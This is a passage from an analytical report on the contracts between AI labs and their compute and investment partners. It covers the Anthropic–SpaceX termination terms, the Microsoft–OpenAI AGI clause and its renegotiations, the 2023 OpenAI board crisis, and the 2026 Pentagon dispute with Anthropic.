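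The termination clause is better documented. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, the companies had expanded the deal. Anthropic would now pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. They kept the 90-day notice period but postponed the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

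If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $12–19 billion from December 2026 until it left, far less than the $120.5 billion maximum. SpaceX can leave just as easily. From early 2027, it could withdraw the capacity with 90 days' notice for any reason, including Anthropic's conduct, without having to show that Anthropic had harmed anyone. A separate right to withdraw capacity over harm to humanity would therefore matter mainly if it let SpaceX act sooner.

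Musk has given mixed signals about using this power. In May he said SpaceX might take the capacity back if computing became "super tight" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). When someone on X later suggested that he could cripple Anthropic, he replied "That's not my style" and pointed out that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites on fair terms (eWeek, *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*).

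The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks that if computing became scarce, SpaceX could use the clause to cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the rate. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing became cheap. Both companies do bear a price risk, but while SpaceX could lose income, Anthropic might be unable to serve its customers.

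Even so, Anthropic might refuse to pay. Twice the current rate would be $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although that revenue was growing fast. SpaceX would also take a risk by cancelling. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily find other users for the capacity, but it said this while arguing that it didn't depend on the contract enough to have to publish it.

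That customer brought SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic said it had spent on short-term computing, so most of that capacity probably came from SpaceX. Anthropic seems to have paid extra for computing it could give up quickly, but the contract also lets a competitor take it away just as quickly.

A better contract would let the lab leave on 90 days' notice but require the supplier to give a year's notice, long enough for the lab to find other chips. If the supplier wanted a right to act on dangerous conduct, the contract should define that conduct and let an independent expert decide whether it had occurred. If it had, the supplier should still have to leave the lab enough capacity to protect its models and shut down its services in an orderly way.

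## Renegotiating the terms: Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

A lab that signs a long contract when it is short of money may find the terms too restrictive once it has customers and other investors. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times, partly for this reason, though Microsoft has wanted changes too.

The table shows the main versions. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Under the AGI clause, the two companies' rights would change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. The February 2026 row describes a joint statement that didn't amend the contract but shows how the companies publicly interpreted it at the time.

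| Date | Who could host OpenAI's models | What Microsoft could do with the technology | How they shared revenue | What each side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Sell products based on it, until AGI | Microsoft could earn a capped return; any revenue share unconfirmed | OpenAI: choice of cloud, and a veto over major decisions. Microsoft: $1 billion, and any claim to AGI |
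| January 2023 | Azure only | Use it in Microsoft's own products, until AGI | Unconfirmed at this date; shares ran both ways by January 2025 | OpenAI: continued exclusivity. Microsoft: $10 billion, and its right to appoint a director |
| January 2025 | API on Azure only; new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | Use models and infrastructure in its products until 2030 | Both ways, until 2030 | OpenAI: a large new Azure commitment. Microsoft: exclusivity on new capacity |
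| October 2025 | API on Azure only, until AGI; other products on any cloud | Use models and products until 2032, even after AGI; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Until a panel verified AGI, over a longer period | OpenAI: sole power to declare AGI, and $250 billion of Azure purchases. Microsoft: first refusal on computing, and rights to consumer hardware |
| February 2026 (statement) | "Stateless" API on Azure only | Unchanged, with an exclusive licence | Unchanged, including sales through other clouds | Nothing |
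| April 2026 | Any cloud, but usually Azure first | Use models and products until 2032, without exclusivity | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | OpenAI: Microsoft's payments, and the chance to stop its own by reaching AGI. Microsoft: exclusivity and uncapped payments |

The table's rows for 2025 and 2026 come from the companies' announcements, which summarize the contracts, so they may omit some exceptions.

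### How the bargaining power shifted

The most valuable right Microsoft obtained in 2019 was the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure, though it may have looked routine at the time. Any major decision needed the agreement of the limited partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire reviewed. Microsoft could therefore block a restructuring, though nobody was yet planning one.

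OpenAI still needed Microsoft badly in 2021. During that year's negotiations, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". In March the companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion, which they did not disclose until January 2023. Anyone who assessed the partnership between those dates was relying on outdated terms, so a reviewer should ask for every amendment, including unannounced ones.

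ChatGPT made OpenAI famous in late 2022 but did not immediately make it less dependent on Microsoft. The companies had begun negotiating the $10 billion investment that summer. Around the time they completed it, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million would-be users for lack of capacity.

By January 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft allowed. Microsoft (2025) announced that month that it would accept a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the work first and could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. The right of first refusal can still deter other cloud providers, because one might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI only for Microsoft to take the contract.

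By the autumn, each company needed the other's agreement. OpenAI wanted to restructure before SoftBank's year-end deadline, and Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the restructuring. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "straightforward but powerful", and *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* noted several concessions that Microsoft seemed to win.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had to agree on how large a stake Microsoft would get in exchange for its right to capped profits. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122–177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation probably suited Microsoft. If its claim was worth $50 billion, for example, that would be a third of a company worth $150 billion but only 14% of one worth $353 billion. In September the companies settled on 32.5%, which new investment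 had diluted to about 27% by the time the deal closed.

On 28 October, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which it gave up its right of first refusal and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later, OpenAI used its new freedom to sign a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS.

### The dispute over OpenAI's agreement with Amazon

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon and a $100 billion expansion of its AWS contract over eight years. AWS would become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. OpenAI and Amazon would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models.

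Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, so the word "stateful" mattered. A stateless API treats each request separately. If an agent spends three days on an insurance claim, the insurer's software has to store the history and send the relevant parts with each request. In a stateful environment, the service keeps that history, along with the agent's permissions and unfinished tasks. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that the distinction had a legal purpose, because Microsoft's exclusive right covered stateless APIs and not the new environment.

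But a model still has to run somewhere to process each step of the insurance claim. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, quoted in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), pointed out that Microsoft would still be paid if Frontier only passed requests to a model on Azure. If the model ran on AWS, Microsoft could argue that Amazon was selling the same API with memory added. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips partly for Frontier and the new environment, which suggests that at least some of the processing would run on AWS.

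On the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Azure would host any stateless API calls resulting from the collaboration with Amazon, and that OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure (OpenAI, 2026). They added that their agreements had "always contemplated" partnerships like this one.

Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (2026). TechSpot relayed an unnamed insider's warning: "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* says Microsoft reportedly thought the deal violated the "spirit, if not the letter" of its agreement.

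The case would have been difficult to win, especially after Microsoft had publicly welcomed the collaboration. Microsoft also owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, so it stood to benefit from Amazon's money. The three companies were already in talks, and Microsoft may have made the threat to improve its position in them.

Microsoft never sued (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). On 27 April it agreed to let OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud, which removed the basis for the dispute. The original contract could have prevented much of the argument by specifying where the model itself had to run, regardless of the software around it.

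### What each side gained in April 2026

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 but are now capped at an amount Microsoft (2026) did not disclose. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) adds that the cap could make OpenAI more attractive to investors before a stock-market listing.

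The cap's value depends on OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%, so OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion of qualifying revenue. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that OpenAI could save $97 billion, which implies that it would otherwise have paid $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion. If OpenAI earns much less than that, Microsoft has given up far less. It is unclear whether earlier payments count towards the cap.

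Microsoft kept an advantage in timing. OpenAI must release products on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so OpenAI would have to wait if Microsoft could not yet support a product but said it intended to. The full contract may set a time limit, and a lab negotiating similar terms should ask for one.

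OpenAI also has limited control over whom Microsoft sells to. In November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. Under the April terms, Microsoft would not pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from those sales. A lab that cares who uses its models therefore needs a say in which customers its cloud partner sells them to.

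### The AGI clause

OpenAI wrote the AGI clause to keep the most powerful systems it might build outside Microsoft's commercial licence. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models, but the clause did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI itself. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* connects the clause to OpenAI's founding mission, which would have been hard to reconcile with giving one company exclusive rights to AGI.

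The 2019 contract, which became public during the Musk trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. If a system outperformed people at nearly all office work but couldn't do construction work, the companies could reasonably disagree about whether it qualified.

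#### The reported profit test

According to The Decoder, The Information later reported that the agreement also required the systems to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. The published definition from the original contract does not include this test, so the companies may have added it after 2019.

A profit test is easier to apply than a judgement about human work, but it serves a different purpose. It would have kept Microsoft's licence in place until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay early investors roughly the most they were entitled to. A dangerous system that OpenAI kept inside the lab might earn nothing and so never qualify, while a safe but extremely profitable product might meet the financial part of the test.

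The same report quoted a source who expected Microsoft to get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, including any AGI. If the source was right, the clause was already much weaker than it appeared. But Microsoft's October 2025 announcement listed access to models developed after AGI as a new right, which is good evidence that the earlier exclusion of those models had some effect.

#### Why it became a bargaining tool

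Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration and that people saw this power as possible leverage for OpenAI. There is little public evidence that OpenAI threatened to use it, but the possibility could affect negotiations even without a threat, because Microsoft was building products and data centres around technology it might lose.

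Financial stakes made it harder to decide neutrally whether to declare AGI. Suppose a lab pays its partner $10 billion a year and declaring AGI would end the payments three years early. The lab would save $30 billion by making the declaration, and the partner would have the same amount to gain by disputing it, whether or not the system was dangerous.

Both chief executives had also dismissed AGI, the concept on which the contract depended. The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the companies announced another agreement that used the term.

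#### The expert panel and what remains

The October 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which protected Microsoft if OpenAI made the claim too early. But the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel apparently had no power to act if OpenAI built such a system and did not declare it. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them.

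The more important change was that Microsoft could now use models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails", until 2032. That ended the clause's original purpose. The rest of the clause mainly determined when OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft, when Azure would lose its API exclusivity, and when Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

The April 2026 amendment ended Azure's exclusivity and made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are probably right about its main commercial effects, but the quoted phrase applies only to the payments. The announcement does not mention OpenAI's research methods, so Microsoft's access to them may still end when the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that comes first.

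The clause did not survive as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission. It lost its central protection in October 2025, six months before most observers said it had ended. The attorneys general who kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control apparently did not insist on this clause, so the two companies could trade it for other things. The "safety guardrails" might preserve some protection if the contract defines them strictly. A reviewer should check whether a decision by OpenAI's safety committee to withhold a model also stops Microsoft from using it.

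### The limits on Microsoft's own AI

Partnership terms can bind the investor as well as the lab. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it could "now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies, which implies that the earlier agreement had prevented or restricted this. OpenAI had good reason to want such a limit because it was sharing its technology with a much richer company, which could use that technology to overtake OpenAI.

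The restriction and the AGI clause together put Microsoft in a weak position, because OpenAI could cut off its access to future models by declaring AGI, and Microsoft had only limited freedom to develop a replacement. Once it had signed these terms, Microsoft would have found it much harder to adopt Gates's proposal that it build its own AI. An investor should estimate the cost of agreeing not to compete with the lab and include it in the price of the deal.

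The October agreement kept a narrower limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were set significantly above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

A computing limit is easier to check than a ban on pursuing AGI, but it weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model trained just under the limit could match one that would originally have needed nine times as much. The April 2026 announcement does not mention these thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

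Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was developing its own frontier models to rely less on OpenAI. This gives Microsoft a better alternative in its next negotiation with OpenAI. It also adds another well-funded company to the race to build AGI. The old restriction had helped to prevent that, even if OpenAI wanted the restriction for commercial reasons.

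### How to write a safeguard that lasts

A lab that wants to keep certain systems outside a partner's licence should define those systems by what they can do. The contract could, for example, name a set of research projects and exclude any model that completes more than half of them without human help. Outside testers would run this test on every major model, including those the lab uses only internally. Tests become outdated, so the companies should review them each year and keep the old ones in force until they agree on replacements.

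A neutral panel needs the power to start an inquiry. Each company could choose one member and an arbitration body could appoint the chair, with none of the three allowed to own shares in either company. Either company, or the lab's safety committee, could also refer a model to the panel, which would have full access and 60 days to decide. The partner should not receive the model until the panel decides.

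The contract also has to deal with licences the partner already holds. Cutting off every model at once would harm customers who had built products on the older ones, and the partner would strongly resist it. A more practical contract would let the partner keep those models, with the lab's safety updates, and exclude only the new system. It should also exclude models trained on the new system's outputs, since the partner could otherwise copy much of what the lab had withheld.

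Payments should continue on the same schedule whatever the panel decides. Microsoft and OpenAI adopted this principle in April 2026, but they had already agreed to give Microsoft access to models developed after AGI. If they had separated payments from the safeguard in 2019, they would have had less reason to fight over the definition of AGI.

Even a well-drafted clause will not last if the two companies can delete it whenever it suits them both. The lab could require that any change to it be approved by someone who gains nothing from the deal, such as an attorney general or a nonprofit director with no stake in the company. Investors may offer less money on those terms because renegotiating later would be harder.

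## What partners did when a lab was in dispute

When a lab gets into trouble, a partner may have only days to decide which of its rights to use. In November 2023 OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, whose cloud partners were also military suppliers, over the lab's limits on military use.

### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

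On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement.

Microsoft had no right to stop OpenAI's board from dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, but it held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computing OpenAI ran on. Semafor reported the weekend after the dismissal that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which would come as computing. Microsoft could therefore have threatened to withhold computing. There is no public evidence that it did, and an interruption would have hurt Microsoft's own products, which used OpenAI's models.

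Talks over Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

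Microsoft's job offer was powerful because OpenAI's researchers could have carried on with much of the same technology on the same cloud. At other companies, they would have had to leave their models behind and wait for chips. If the staff left, the directors risked keeping legal control of a company with almost no employees.

Other investors also wanted Altman back. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Reuters reported that some investors were exploring a lawsuit against the directors. Their case would have been weak, because OpenAI had warned in writing that the mission came first.

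Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Microsoft soon gained its observer seat.

### The messages about the new board

Earlier that Tuesday, Altman had texted with Nadella, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith about possible directors. The candidates' names became public during Musk v. OpenAI, when the court released a less redacted version of the thread, which GeekWire described.

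| Person | Response from Microsoft's executives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo | No reported objection when Altman proposed them | Taylor joined the board; D'Angelo, already a director, stayed |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky a proposition"; Nadella asked to call him | Joined, and served until November 2025 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined later |
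| Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb | Scott called her "great", and Nadella liked the message | Did not join |
| Ursula Burns, Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore | Nadella suggested Burns; Smith suggested the other two | Did not join |
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | A "strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Did not join |

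Scott listed six other people, none of whom joined the board, and offered half-seriously to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself. In all, Microsoft's executives suggested or praised eleven outsiders without objecting to them. Only Desmond-Hellmann became a director, and she was not on the three-person board that took over in November.

This record is weak support for the claim that Microsoft was choosing OpenAI's board. Microsoft's objections look more effective, since Greene and Gordon both stayed off, but the thread doesn't show whether anyone outside it was seriously considering either of them. Summers is the best test of their effect because a senior Microsoft executive opposed him and he joined anyway. Altman wrote "id accept it", which suggests he was passing on a compromise with the outgoing directors rather than his own first choice. He then asked the Microsoft executives,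 "can you guys live with it?"

That question is better evidence of Microsoft's influence than the list of names. Altman apparently thought he needed Microsoft's consent, or at least wanted it, before settling who would oversee him. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board did have that legal power, but directors trying to stop their staff from leaving for Microsoft would have found it hard to choose someone Microsoft strongly opposed.

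Nadella told the court that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported. That is a sensible reason to keep someone off a board that would see Microsoft's plans. However, when Scott endorsed Kilgore, he mentioned her service on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and his own list included a former LinkedIn chief executive. Ties to Microsoft could also have compromised a director's independence, because the board had to negotiate with Microsoft.

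Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors with the "right sort of maturity" to keep it from blowing up. Most of the people named in the thread had run or helped to run large companies, which fits his answer. No one with expertise in AI safety joined the board until 2024, when it added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

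### Why the directors gave way

The CMA gave more weight to the threatened resignations than to Microsoft's influence, but the order of events makes the two hard to separate. Although employees were already protesting over the weekend, their letter threatening to move to Microsoft circulated after Nadella had announced the new team.

Records of when each employee signed, what shares they held, and when Microsoft first promised jobs for everyone would help explain why employees signed. If most had committed themselves before they heard of the promise, Microsoft made their threat more credible but did not create it. If people with shares to sell were much more likely to sign than recent recruits with none, the $86 billion valuation probably mattered, in addition to loyalty to Altman.

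The directors may also have changed their minds about what was best for the mission. They had dismissed Altman without explaining their reasons in detail, and Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation. After nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the directors could reasonably have decided that an OpenAI led by Altman was safer than the same researchers working inside Microsoft. They did not concede everything. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman did not regain his until 2024, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation. Notes of the directors' final discussions would show whether they valued these terms or simply wanted to end the crisis. There is no sign that a government pressed for either result.

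### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

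Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

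On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, or name the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

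Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do business with the military, so Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and a lab they partly owned and supplied, and whose models they resold. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thought the law applied only to the companies' work on defence contracts.

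The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter applied only to using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. For about five days, though, the partners had to plan without knowing whether they could lawfully keep Anthropic as a customer.

### What the cloud partners did

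Anthropic's partners had no publicly known contractual right to decide how the military could use Claude, and Amazon and Google had no vote on it. Their most obvious means of pressure was withholding money, computing power or sales.

**Amazon** was the most cautious in public. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth shortly before or during the crisis and that Anthropic came up. Fortune (2026), citing that report, said Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Jassy also spoke with Amodei. He may have pressed for a compromise in either conversation, but neither man has described them publicly.

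The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote in a letter on 4 March that it was "concerned" by reports of a possible designation. The letter did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). A company can object through a trade group without naming itself, so the letter is weak evidence of how strongly Amazon felt.

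Amazon kept selling Claude. According to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*, AWS told customers they could use it for anything unconnected with the Pentagon, and said it was helping military customers "transition to alternatives running on AWS". A cloud provider that sells several models can still collect the computing revenue when a contract drops one of them. Amazon therefore had less to lose from the designation than Anthropic did, as long as the wider ban didn't take effect.

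**Google** also confirmed that Claude would remain available for non-defence work. Thirty-eight AI researchers and engineers, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

**Microsoft** went furthest. Its lawyers first concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. On 10 March it asked the court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. Microsoft (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but given its contractors no time. Contractors would have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, rebuild some of them and perhaps renegotiate their own contracts.

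Microsoft also took a position on Anthropic's two limits, telling the court that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or create a situation in which "autonomous machines could independently start a war". The second part is narrower than Anthropic's limit, because it would not rule out a weapon that selects and kills people on its own during a war that humans had started. Microsoft did not ask the court to rule that Anthropic was right about either limit. It said the most important reason for a pause was to let the two sides negotiate.

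Microsoft had commercial reasons to intervene. It had launched Copilot Cowork, a product built on Claude, the day before, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $30 billion on Azure, GeekWire reported. But Amazon had more money invested in Anthropic and had not commented publicly on the lawsuit by then. Both companies also had Pentagon contracts to protect. So neither financial interest nor fear of the government explains on its own why Microsoft spoke and Amazon didn't. Amazon may have thought Jassy could achieve more in private, and a record of his meeting with Hegseth would be the best way to check.

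Neither Amazon nor Google seems to have punished Anthropic financially. In April, weeks after the designation, both promised the lab tens of billions of dollars more. By then a court had blocked the wider ban, which had been the main threat to their investments.

Amazon played a more direct role in a second dispute, over the government's June order to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Jassy had reportedly raised concerns about the model. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, an outside expert from the cybersecurity firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said Amazon's report showed that Fable could find security bugs in at least four programs, but that this was far from dangerous.

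### What financial investors did

Investors had little reason to fight for the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million but paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025, about 75 minutes of revenue at the company's February 2026 rate. Investors worried much more about Anthropic's other customers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) put the amount that investors stood to lose at $60 billion.

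According to Reuters' sources, investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed solutions with other shareholders. Some investors called people they knew in the administration. Others complained that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have built good relationships with, and one person briefed on the talks called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

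Investors pressed Anthropic to compromise, but not very hard. Several told Bloomberg that they kept quiet even when they disagreed, because Amodei was firmly in control and Anthropic was among their most valuable holdings. Some backed the company whatever it decided. A few also told Reuters that Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stand.

A group of investors and foundations, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, does not show that they own shares in the company, so the brief is not evidence of how Anthropic's backers felt about the dispute.

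### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts have reached different results.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system | "Any person" manipulating a product so that it fails to work |
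| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Next step | Government's appeal of an earlier order, on hold pending the D.C. ruling | Anthropic's request of 13 October for the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The second ruling mattered most for the cloud partners. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) noted that her decision remained in effect after the D.C. ruling.

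The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but said the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. The judges replied that the company shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI that stayed "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

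Her warning matters to anyone investing in a lab because every frontier developer trains new versions of its models. Under the majority's reasoning, any lab's refusal to allow a lawful military use could therefore help justify excluding it. A partner that sells to the Pentagon should find out which of its products contain the lab's models and how long it would take to replace them. It should also ask which restrictions the lab would keep even if it lost government customers.

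### Why Anthropic did not back down

Anthropic's two limits did not change in any published agreement, though Anthropic might have accepted some compromise. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". If the two sides were close, the wording could have either kept the limits or quietly weakened them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had rejected an earlier offer, saying the legal language would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

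The timing suggests that Anthropic held out mainly because of its own judgement. It had kept the same limits for two years and defended them in private emails from December, before the dispute became public and investors became involved. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have been odd if he had mainly wanted to keep the contract or win a public fight.

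Employees probably reinforced that decision. Many had joined Anthropic for its approach to safety, and competitors would have been eager to hire them. But there is no public evidence that they threatened to resign en masse, as OpenAI's employees did. Internal surveys or messages from February could show whether managers feared mass resignations or simply agreed with their staff.

Government pressure affected Anthropic's business greatly but apparently did little to change its limits. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion within a few weeks, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Growing sales made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, whereas a lab with the same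 views but falling revenue and a large computing bill might have signed.

OpenAI offers a partial comparison. It reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and one of its policy staff said it had the same red lines as Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had described "safety theater". If OpenAI did secure the same limits, poor relations and negotiating style explain much of Anthropic's dispute, as some Anthropic investors believed. If it didn't, the two labs made different decisions under similar pressure. Comparing the full OpenAI contract with the draft Michael sent on 4 March would settle much of this question.

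## Measuring how far a lab depends on its partners

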